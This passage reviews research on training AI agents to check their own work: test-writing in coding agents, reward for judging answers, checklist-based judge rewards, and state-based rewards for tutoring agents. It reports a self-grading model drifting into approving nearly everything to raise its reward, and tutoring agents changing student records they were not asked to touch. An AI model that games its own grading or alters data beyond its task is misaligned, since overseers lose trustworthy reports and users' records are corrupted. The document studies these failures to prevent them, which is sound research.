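Reinforcement learning on agent tasks can also make agents check more, and unlike SCVD, it doesn't need a stronger model to imitate. *CodeMidas* removed working features from 3,185 open-source codebases and had an agent, MiMo-V2.5, write them again from a description. The agent received a reward of 1 or 0 based on tests it never saw, so it had to devise its own.

During training, the number of distinct checks the agent ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53 per run. On 200 tasks not used in training, runs in which the agent wrote and executed its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than runs in which it didn't (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). The researchers compared runs on the same task at the same stage of training, so neither easier tasks nor a better-trained model can explain the difference.

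This is still only an association, because the agent chose when to write checks. In some runs it may have interpreted the description more accurately, which would help it write both better code and better tests. In others it may have got stuck and stopped without testing anything. To measure the effect of the checks, researchers would have to require or forbid them in randomly chosen runs. Chen and colleagues did something similar by prompting agents to write new test files or not to write them, and found no statistically significant difference.

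Training raised the pass rate on the same 200 tasks from 35.0% to 44.7%. The checks could account for only about 4 of those 9.7 points, even if the whole 4.2 points came from them and every run had gone from having no such checks to having them.

The researchers also counted checks on three benchmarks that weren't part of the training:

| Benchmark | Distinct checks after the last edit, early → late | Score, before → after training |
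|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repository problems) | 0.80 → 0.96 | not given here |
| ProgramBench (whole programs) | 0.93 → 0.99 | 4.5 → 21.5 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (terminal tasks) | 2.01 → 2.61 | 63.7 → 72.2 |

On ProgramBench, the score rose by 17 points while the number of checks hardly changed, so most of the gain must have come from something other than more checks. The agent also began reading much more of the codebase before its first edit. All three benchmarks consist of coding or terminal work with a hidden grader.

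### Rewards for judging an answer correctly

*CodeMidas* rewards a check only if it leads to better code, but training can also reward the judgment itself. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, three small Qwen2.5 models answered math problems, and a program marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. Each model was then shown a problem with one of its own answers and had to judge whether the answer was correct. It earned a reward for matching the program's verdict, but not for solving problems.

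Unlike the simple RLVR reward, this one encourages a model to admit failure, because the model gets the full reward for correctly judging its own answer to be wrong. The researchers also used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that approved everything would be correct only half the time.

They tested the trained models on solutions written by another model. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

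| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve problems | Trained to judge answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to judge helped all three models, but for the largest one, ordinary training on solving problems helped almost as much. The advantage of rewarding judgment directly may therefore shrink in larger models, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

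Learning to judge answers also helped the models produce them. On six math benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% when trained only to judge answers and 38.9% when trained to solve problems, and the judge-trained version used about a quarter as many tokens. The researchers think it had learned when a check was worthwhile and so wrote fewer useless ones. Judge training may also have favored shorter responses, since a verdict can take less writing than a solution.

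These six benchmarks are all math, so the gains don't show that the skill extends to other subjects. The training also gave the model all the evidence it needed to make a judgment, whereas an agent has to find its own. A developer could reward an agent for predicting a hidden grader's verdict on its finished work, but would still need such a grader.

### Checklists in place of an exact grader

When work has no exact grader, a language model can judge it and supply the reward, but the judge's mistakes then affect the reward. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tried to make this more reliable in *Soft-SVeRL* by splitting each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. If a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the checklist has a question for each requirement. The reward is the share of questions that the judge answers with yes.

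Averaging a judge's verdicts on several yes-or-no questions can give a steadier reward than relying on one verdict. A single verdict can have a variance as high as 1/4. If the judge's errors on K questions are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), or 1/24 for a checklist of six. In practice the errors may well be correlated, which reduces the benefit. Averaging also gives partial credit for incomplete work, so an agent that emails a customer about a refund but never issues it could earn half the reward.

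Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Command R7B, on prompts whose requirements a program could check. In the main experiment, they used the program only for evaluation, so they could measure exactly how well an inexact reward worked. Rewards from a separate 20-billion-parameter judge raised the share of responses that met the requirements in IFEval from 73.9% to 84.2%. For comparison, they also trained the model with the program's exact rewards, which raised the share to 88.9%.

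The quality of the checklist mattered as much as the judge. In a shorter run with the same judge, the score was 82.4% with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1 but only 75.1% with checklists that Command R7B wrote itself. Bad checklists omit a requirement, combine several into one question, or add a vague one, such as whether the response is engaging. The judge also marked about 28% of broken requirements as met, even when it checked them one at a time.

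The researchers then let the model grade itself, and it failed much more seriously, with its IFEval score falling from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. With a separate judge, a model can raise its reward only by writing responses that the judge approves. A model that grades itself uses the same weights to write and to judge, so training can also raise the reward by making it a more lenient judge. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse" because the model ends up approving almost everything.

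They prevented the collapse with three additions:

- The model judges each requirement several times, which reduces the effect of a single careless verdict.
- It also trains as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, which it labels itself when its repeated verdicts largely agree.
- A penalty discourages "yes" verdicts on responses that failed at least part of the checklist.

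The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, only about 3 points above the starting score. A stronger penalty reduced the gain, possibly because the model then rejected good work too. The method also depends on reliably labeled examples, which a developer may not have for open-ended tasks. Freezing the judge keeps it from becoming more lenient, but doesn't make a weak judge useful. When a fixed copy of the original model supplied the reward, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost the same as the starting score.

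The tests outside the training domain covered math. With separate judges, accuracy rose from 87.6% to about 90% on MATH500 and by about 4 points on the 2024 AIME. These tests measured whether the model solved the problems, not whether it could tell that its answer was wrong. None of the tasks involved an environment, so they also can't show whether checklist rewards would make an agent look for evidence.

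### Rewards for the right environment state

A program can sometimes grade only part of an agent's work. In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) studied tutoring agents that write lessons and keep records of what each student has learned. In one task, a student asked for an explanation of conditional probability. The agent wrote an accurate handout, then logged a learning event that updated the student's profile, even though the student had not submitted any work.

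This kind of error was common. The original model, Qwen3.8-27B, produced satisfactory content in 169 of 180 runs, but in 77 of those it changed the records wrongly or broke another rule of the task. An agent that only reread its lesson would have missed these errors.

To train the model, Wang and colleagues saved the environment state around every tool call and calculated the reward as

R = (1 − C) × (0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J).

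T is the share of required changes that the agent made, and P is the share of rules about order and procedure that it followed, such as reading a student's history before logging an attempt. A program calculates both. J is a language model's score for the content, based on the saved files and tool results rather than the agent's claims. C is 1 if the agent made any forbidden change, which cancels the whole reward, and 0 otherwise. The agent doesn't see these scores while it works.

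After an agent was trained on 1,000 tasks, its success rate on 60 new tutoring tasks rose from 51.5% to 80.7%. A run counted as a success only if both the content and the records were right. The number of runs that failed a required check of the records fell from 63 to 1 out of 180, while the quality of the content stayed the same.

Much of this improvement came from leaving records alone. On explanation tasks, where the agent should not touch the student's profile, successes rose from 13 to 30 out of 30. On diagnostic tasks, where the agent has to read the student's history and then update the profile selectively, it succeeded in 12 of 30 runs both before and after training. In one run, the trained agent correctly explained a student's programming error but changed the profile without first reading the earlier records.

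Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward doesn't single out the step that went wrong, because it applies equally to every step in the run. An agent can learn from it to make fewer changes, but has more trouble learning which change needs a check first. In some cases, the agent did learn to gather information before acting. When a request for a study plan left out the student's goal or available time, the agent had to ask before saving the plan, and successes on these tasks rose from 0 to 16 out of 21. The researchers trained one model, using only the complete method, so their results don't show which part of the reward produced which habit.

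They also ran eight benchmarks outside tutoring, and no change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the agent solved 102 of 114 tasks before training and 100 after. The original model had little room to improve there, but the result is no evidence that an agent that has learned to protect student records becomes more careful with phone accounts. As in the other studies, these benchmarks measured task success, not checking.

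### Better checks without training

If trained habits don't carry over, an agent could instead work out new checks for each task. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) left the model's weights unchanged and let the system rewrite its own instructions during a task. The system's Actor does the work and its Evaluator inspects the result with tools, but neither receives a grade.

In one task, the system had to prepare a budget workbook. The Evaluator first checked only for the expected labels and headers. A revised version read the expense and revenue cells so the system could recalculate the totals. The system adopts new checks only if a fixed reviewer prefers the new Evaluator's report to the old one's on the same work, whichever report it reads first.

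The table shows the percentage of tasks the system solved on two benchmarks with hidden graders, one of office workflows and one of banking requests.

| Procedure | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial Evaluator | 31.2 | 40.5 |
| Full method, but with the Evaluator's checks fixed | 35.4 | 47.1 |
| Full method | 37.0 | 49.5 |
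| A different search method, guided by the benchmark's scores | 42.6 | 56.4 |

Rewriting the checks added only about 2 points, roughly the variation between runs. But in a separate test, the revised Evaluator chose better than the initial one from the same sets of finished attempts. Better execution can't explain that result, so it is fairly direct evidence of better checking.

Lin and colleagues also tested the method on 133 professional tasks from GDPval, such as producing documents, and had a language model score the results against a rubric. The method beat the best alternative that used no outside feedback by 2.3 points. These tasks are closer to open-ended work than the coding benchmarks are, although someone still had to write the rubric. The system discards its revised instructions after each task, so if it learns to recalculate the totals in one budget, it still starts the next budget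 with its original checks.
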